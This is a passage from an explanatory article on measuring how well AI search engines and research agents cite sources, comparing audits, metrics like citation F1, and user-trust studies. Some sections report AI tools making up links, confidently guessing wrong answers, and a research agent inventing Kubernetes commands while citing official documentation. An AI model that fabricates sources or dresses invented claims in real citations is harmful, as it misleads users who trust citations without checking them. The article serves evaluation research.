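The 11% may be too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. But the test was lenient in other ways. The 89% of claims that passed include 4.4% with only loose support, such as an expected end time for the 2026 Oscars taken from a page about the 2025 ceremony. The model that split the overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a hand-checked sample, so the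 test didn't cover those facts.

Oumi's lower figure for AI Overviews, 67% of claims supported, doesn't contradict this one because the methods differed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used trending queries instead of short factual questions, and checked whole pages instead of linked passages. Neither figure measures citation recall. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions, describes the 11% as claims "unsupported by their citations", which could give the impression that the researchers checked each claim against its own citation.

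Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, used both kinds of check. They put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents and published a snapshot from August 27, 2025. GPT-5 judged every combination of a statement and a listed source, which gave them three measures:

- **Citation accuracy:** the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- **Unsupported statements:** the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
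- **Citation thoroughness:** the share of all supporting pairs of statement and source that the answer actually cites.

Thoroughness differs from citation recall because it rewards citing every source that supports a statement. The paper's example has six relevant statements and seven citations. Four citations are accurate, each on a different statement, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10, but citation recall is 4/6 because a reader can check four of the six statements. Citation F1 is 0.62, while the harmonic mean of accuracy and thoroughness is 0.47.

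These are the results for the four search engines:

| Search engine | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 68.3% | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| Bing | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |

GPT-5's deep research mode did better than any of them, with an accuracy of 79.1% and only 12.5% of statements unsupported. But the results for research agents call for caution. In three of the seven configurations, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although their definitions don't require this. The paper also gives two figures for the accuracy of Gemini's research agent, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text. The judge's verdicts on support correlated at 0.62 with people's verdicts on a sample of 100.

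### Why the figures can't be pooled

Only the 2023 audit reports citation F1. The others report separate rates that answer different questions:

| Audit | Compares each statement with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | its own citations, together and one by one | precision, recall, F1 |
| Du and colleagues | each page it cites | accuracy, number of supported citations |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | every listed source | accuracy, thoroughness, unsupported statements |
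| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | all cited pages together | share of claims with support |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | each page it cites | working links, relevance, fact check |

Combining one audit's precision with another's recall would give an F1 that doesn't describe any real set of answers. Rankings can also differ between tests that use the same name for a measure. Du and colleagues ranked Perplexity's research agent above Gemini's, and Gemini's above OpenAI's, on citation accuracy. In *DeepTRACE*, OpenAI's agent scored highest of the three at 79.1%, followed by Perplexity's at 58.0% and Gemini's at 50.3%. The products, questions and judge all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's citations improved or *DeepTRACE*'s test suited them better.

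Comparisons over time are just as risky. *DeepTRACE* found about 0.5 citations per statement in Perplexity's search answers, and 49% of the citations were accurate, so at most about a quarter of all statements had an accurate citation. Even if all of those were among the 82% of statements that were relevant, recall would be no higher than about 0.30 and F1 no higher than 0.37. The gap between this and perplexity.ai's 0.71 from 2023 doesn't show that the engine got much worse, because the tests were different. More than half of the *DeepTRACE* questions were debate questions, many with a built-in bias, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The unit of text and the judge also differed.

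Some papers use the same names for different quantities. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines citation precision as the share of cited papers that appear on an official list. In one test, the model could cite only papers on the list, so its precision was necessarily 1.00, but the cited papers supported just 37% of the claims that cited them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts cited documents instead of citations, so a page that an answer cites ten times counts once.

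Audits also differ in how they treat links that don't open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13% of cited web addresses are made up, and warns that measures of support are too high if they ignore these addresses. If 10% of an engine's links lead nowhere and 80% of the rest support their statements, its precision is 72%, but an audit that drops the dead links would report 80%. *DeepTRACE* drops the roughly 15% of addresses that it couldn't read, some of which were behind paywalls.

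According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability. Anyone who wants to rank today's engines by citation F1 therefore has to collect and score their answers directly.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Choose β and the mix of questions before seeing any scores. If the order changes at a nearby β, report where.
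2. Put the same questions to every engine in the same few days, and publish the results for each type of question as well as the total.
3. Record the product, model, mode and search limit. If users can choose between a quick search and a research mode, test them separately.
4. Save each cited page as soon as the answer arrives, because the page may change or disappear.
5. Score every answer with the same units, precision rule and judge. Avoid a judge from a company whose product is in the test, and check its error rates on hand-labeled answers from each engine.
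6. Count made-up links as bad citations. Report real pages that the judge couldn't open separately, and treat them the same way for every engine.
7. Publish the share of questions that each engine answered, and compare F1 on the questions that all of them answered.
8. Publish the separate rates and counts next to F1. If the confidence interval for the difference between two engines includes zero, call the result a tie on F1 and report how their precision and recall differ.

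## What a high citation F1 does not show

An engine can get the highest citation F1 in a fair comparison and still give answers that are false, unhelpful or unsafe to act on. The score measures only how well the cited pages support the text, though readers may take a high score to mean more.

### Truth and the quality of the sources

Citation F1 doesn't check whether an answer is true. An answer that repeats a web page's claim that vitamin C cures measles gets full credit if it links to the page, while an answer that correctly denies the claim but cites no source scores zero. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and say that verifiability is not factuality. They argue that it is hard to settle whether any but very simple statements are true, and that citations let readers look at the source and decide for themselves.

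A higher F1 can therefore go with less accurate answers. Imagine two engines that attach one citation to every statement, so that precision, recall and F1 are all equal. The first has an F1 of 0.90 but relies on careless websites, and only 80% of its supported statements are true. The second has an F1 of 0.60, and 95% of its supported statements are true. If 85% of the unsupported statements are true for both engines, the overall shares of true statements are:

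First engine: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.805

Second engine: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.910

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that disinformation groups flood the web with propaganda to influence what AI systems retrieve, and cites earlier research that found Russian disinformation in Western systems. An engine that faithfully summarized and cited those pages would get a perfect F1. The paper's own method avoids this by first scoring the credibility of the cited sources and then checking whether they support the assistant's statements.

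For health questions, *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. Citation F1 measures support, and it also covers existence if the evaluator counts made-up links as bad citations. It doesn't measure whether the source is good enough, which depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and the patients it covered. For example, a small trial in healthy young men can fully support a sentence about a drug but be a poor guide to whether a pregnant woman should take it.

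In an audit of medical chatbots, researchers tested accuracy directly by having two experts in each subject rate the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They scored the references separately for accuracy and completeness. The experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic, and the references were also poor, so the audit doesn't show how often well-cited answers are wrong.

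It still makes sense to keep truth out of the F1 formula, because a judge can check support by reading one page, while checking truth takes an expert or a reliable answer key. A good citation also lets a suspicious reader see that the measles claim came from a company that sells vitamins. But an evaluator should also report correctness on questions with known answers and, for subjects such as medicine, the share of citations that lead to sources experts consider reliable.

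User ratings are not a good substitute for those expert judgments. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people compared two anonymous AI search answers and voted for the better one. Answers tended to win more votes if they cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and fewer if they cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for news. The votes may therefore partly reflect how well a source fitted the question, and they don't show that social media is more reliable than Wikipedia.

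### Usefulness

Gao and colleagues' tests of the two copying shortcuts show that an answer can have good citations without being useful. These are the results on ASQA, out of 100.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of it | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

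The paper's main results give ChatGPT's precision as 72.5 instead of 63.0. ChatGPT's F1 is about 73 or 68, depending on which precision is right, and both are far below the shortcuts' scores of about 99.

Fluency here is an automatic comparison with human writing, and correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the text. An evaluator needs both measures, because the whole passage scored only about 5 points below ChatGPT's answers on correctness, and the two-sentence version scored slightly above them on fluency.

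The correctness measure also has to be good. On ELI5, Gao and colleagues first measured word overlap with human answers, and the copied passage scored 19.1 against ChatGPT's 20.6. When they measured how many of the human answer's main claims each answer contained, the copied passage scored 3.0 and ChatGPT scored 12.0.

Answers can also be fairly correct and badly cited. On ASQA, when ChatGPT wrote answers from memory and a system added citations afterward, the answers scored 38.3 on correctness, close to the 40.4 ChatGPT reached when given sources, but their citation F1 was only 26.7. A correctness score therefore can't replace citation F1 either.

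In the 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found that engines with higher citation precision tended to get lower ratings for usefulness, measured by how strongly annotators agreed that an answer was helpful and informative. The correlation across the four engines was -0.96. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest rating (4.62).

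Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. Bing Chat's sentences were the most similar to the pages they cited. A page is likely to support a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. For example, one essay question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Ordinary search results for it were about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from such pages and cited them accurately.

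The copying explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule. It is based on only four data points, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about -1.00 to 0.01. The ratings also differ by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. With F1 in place of precision, the correlation calculated from the published averages is -0.67, and it is mostly due to YouChat.

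The annotators rated usefulness before they checked any citations. An answer full of confident, unsupported statements could impress them at that stage, which may explain some of YouChat's high rating. The audit therefore shows that an answer can make a good first impression without good citations, but not that better citations make answers less useful. A fairer test would have the annotators rate usefulness again after checking the sources. Without that second rating, an evaluator can report how many of the essential facts each answer includes, as TREC does.

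### Whether the source shaped the answer

A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a page to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped cause it. Citation F1 can't distinguish a faithful citation from one added afterwards, because the text and link may be identical.

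They tested the model Command R+, which its developer trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copied a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

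When the phrase was added to a passage that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

The claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from a test designed to make the model cite altered passages. The 57% is the share of those passages that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that it added afterwards. It also excludes cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the second answer, which were 30 to 37% of the total across the three versions of the test. If those cases counted as passages the model didn't cite, the figure would be about 36 to 40%.

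Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four words from each sentence, ran a control with nothing planted, and kept every case in the count. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on NaturalQuestions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on a third set of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set based on web text. These rates are much lower than the earlier study's, but the models, prompts and scoring all differ, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the gap.

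In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman TV episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

The experiment also included three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original model, and one scored 3 points worse on the web text. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

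Both experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but neither measures how often a citation supports its claim and is still unfaithful. A plot summary that ends in "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify his role or the film, so a careful judge should reject that citation, and F1 would fall. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model which cites a passage containing its own words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this happened.

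*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example with a perfect citation score. Asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents on the official list. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and reran the model. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, and a document counted as influential even if removing it changed only the citations. The perfect score also came from matching the official list, not from a judge checking whether the documents supported the answer.

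For a reader who only wants to check a statement, it hardly matters whether the engine found the source before or after writing it. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference can still give the reader a good one. The order matters more to someone who needs to know what an answer depends on, such as a hospital looking for every answer based on a retracted study. To test for this dependence, the evaluator should remove or alter each cited source, run the engine again, and report how often the statement changes. If it doesn't change, the engine may not have used the source, or it may have had the same information from somewhere else.

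Citing a real source for an invented claim is a different failure, which F1 should catch. Hirsch and colleagues describe a research agent that made up a procedure for Google's Kubernetes service, including commands that don't exist in the official documentation, and then cited that documentation. In another case, one agent wrote down unsupported statistics with a citation, and the agent that assembled the report copied both the statistics and the citation. Because the final sentence matched the first agent's notes exactly, a judge who compared the report with those notes would pass it. The judge therefore has to read the cited document itself.

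### When the one unsupported statement matters most

Citation F1 doesn't account for how important each statement is. A medical answer might have ten statements with one citation each. Nine, such as "Paracetamol is a common painkiller", are fully supported by their sources. The tenth gives the maximum dose for a child, but its source doesn't mention children. Recall, precision and F1 are all 0.90, and they would be the same if the dose were supported and the statement about a common painkiller weren't. If the engine gave no citation for the dose, F1 would rise to 0.95.

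Average F1 also doesn't show how unsupported statements are spread across answers. Suppose each of 100 answers has ten statements, one of which lacks support. Average F1 is 0.90, and no answer is fully supported. If 90 of the answers were fully supported and the other ten had no support at all, average F1 would also be 0.90, but a reader could check every statement in 90% of the answers.

It therefore helps to report the share of answers in which every statement is fully supported. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured this with SourceCheckup, an automatic system that checks medical answers against their sources. They tested seven language models on 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of the answers were not fully supported. For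 GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

Those two figures for GPT-4o also suggest that the failures cluster. If each statement failed independently 30% of the time, only 49% of two-statement answers would have full support, and only 3% of ten-statement answers. Unless GPT-4o's answers were extremely short, some must have had many unsupported statements while others had none. Failures seem to cluster in Google's AI Overviews too. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and 11% of the claims lacked support. Independent failures would leave roughly 22% of the overviews fully supported. The actual figure was 42%, though differences in length would account for some of the gap.

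The share of fully supported answers has two drawbacks. First, it is lower for longer answers, even at the same recall. If an engine has a recall of 0.95 and its failures are independent, 77% of its five-statement answers would be fully supported, but only 36% of its 20-statement answers. An evaluator should therefore report the average number of statements per answer alongside the share. Second, a missing source for "Paracetamol is a common painkiller" lowers the share as much as a missing source for the dose.

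An evaluator could fix the second problem by weighting statements. If the dose counts ten times as much as each other statement, recall in the example drops from 0.90 to 9/19, or 0.47. But there is no obvious reason to choose ten over five or 50. A simpler option is to list the kinds of statement that could do serious harm, such as doses, drug interactions and legal deadlines, and report their recall separately. The evaluator should write the list before seeing any scores.

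### Whether readers check the citations

Liu and colleagues note that users may not check sources, especially when an answer sounds confident. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports this. In it, 303 people each asked ten questions on a website and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers. The site showed each person no citations, one or five. Some people saw links to the top Google results for the answer, and others saw random links from other participants' questions.

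People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random links. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. They may have read sources for even fewer answers, since they could see a citation's address by hovering the mouse over it.

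People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This could mean that checking exposed bad citations, or that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check its citations. Nobody was told to check, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

At that rate, readers would rarely notice bad citations. If a quarter of an engine's citations don't support their statements, and each reader who checks opens one at random, only about 2.4% of answers (0.098 × 0.25) would lead a reader to a bad citation.

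Users don't reliably vote against answers with bad citations either. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes and found that answers with more citations were more likely to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each citation supported its claim. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

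These correlations don't prove that adding irrelevant links wins votes, because people also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. But they do suggest that training an engine on these votes would do little to discourage irrelevant links.

Researchers seem to be more careful readers. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar website for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons by 102 researchers who could look at the cited sources. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its citations were spread over more sources by one standard deviation, but fell by 3.5 points when its total number of citations was one standard deviation higher. The effects were in the same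 direction in a set of 169 comparisons by people with PhDs.

The two websites differ in their users, questions and answers, so it isn't clear that expertise or access to the sources explains the contrast. Still, evidently not everyone shares the public's preference for more citations.

Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models, which couldn't open the sources. A wider spread of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 points for the same difference in spread when the researchers judged. One model, Skywork-Critic, also penalized answers with more citations by 12.8 points. An evaluator who asks a language model which answer is better, without giving it the sources, may therefore be measuring the model's preference for certain citation patterns.

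Because few people check citations, citation F1 is more important: it can reveal bad citations that readers and voters miss. But it can't show that anyone benefits from the good ones. To find that out, an evaluator needs to watch people use the engine and report how often they open a source, how long checking takes, and how often they catch an unsupported statement.

### Missing pages and copies

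A reader who does click a citation may find nothing there. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search found the original article in the first three results, so the articles weren't obscure.

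The tools nevertheless made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites. They also tended to guess when they couldn't find the answer, and the paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee that the company's chatbot would cite the publisher correctly.

The test doesn't give a citation F1, because the tools had to identify an article rather than support a set of statements. But it shows a problem that F1 doesn't detect, even if the evaluator counts made-up links as bad citations. A copied article gets full credit because it supports a statement as well as the original does. That is reasonable if the only aim is to check the statement, but the copy may lack later corrections, and the reader may not learn who did the reporting.

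Wrong references remain common in some settings. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5.0's citations to journal articles were fully verified in one test, compared with 36% of its citations to books. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of links that open and lead to the right page. For news, counting how many lead to the original publisher is also useful.

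### What to report with the score

The table compares two imaginary engines with the same F1, using six figures that cover the most common misreadings of F1. Both engines' statements and citations are pooled over the same questions.

| Measure | Engine X | Engine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Citation F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Citation coverage | 100% | 67% |
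| Average length of cited text | 900 words | 60 words |
| Answers with full support throughout | 35% | 5% |
| Correct answers | 70% | 88% |

Engine X cites a source for every statement, but one in five citations doesn't support its statement, and a reader can't tell which without searching through long pages. Engine Y leaves a third of its statements uncited, but the citations it does give always support their statements and are quick to check. Engine Y seems safer for people who rarely open links, because it is more often correct and readers can see which statements lack a source. Engine X would suit a professional fact-checker who plans to open every link and wants a source to start from.

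Schreieder and colleagues recommend measuring correctness whenever text with citations is evaluated, for any task. Correctness should be reported separately, because averaging it with F1 would let good citations make up for wrong answers. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the evaluator should also report recall for high-risk statements and the quality of the sources, because they could not detect an unsupported dose or a false medical website from any of the six figures.
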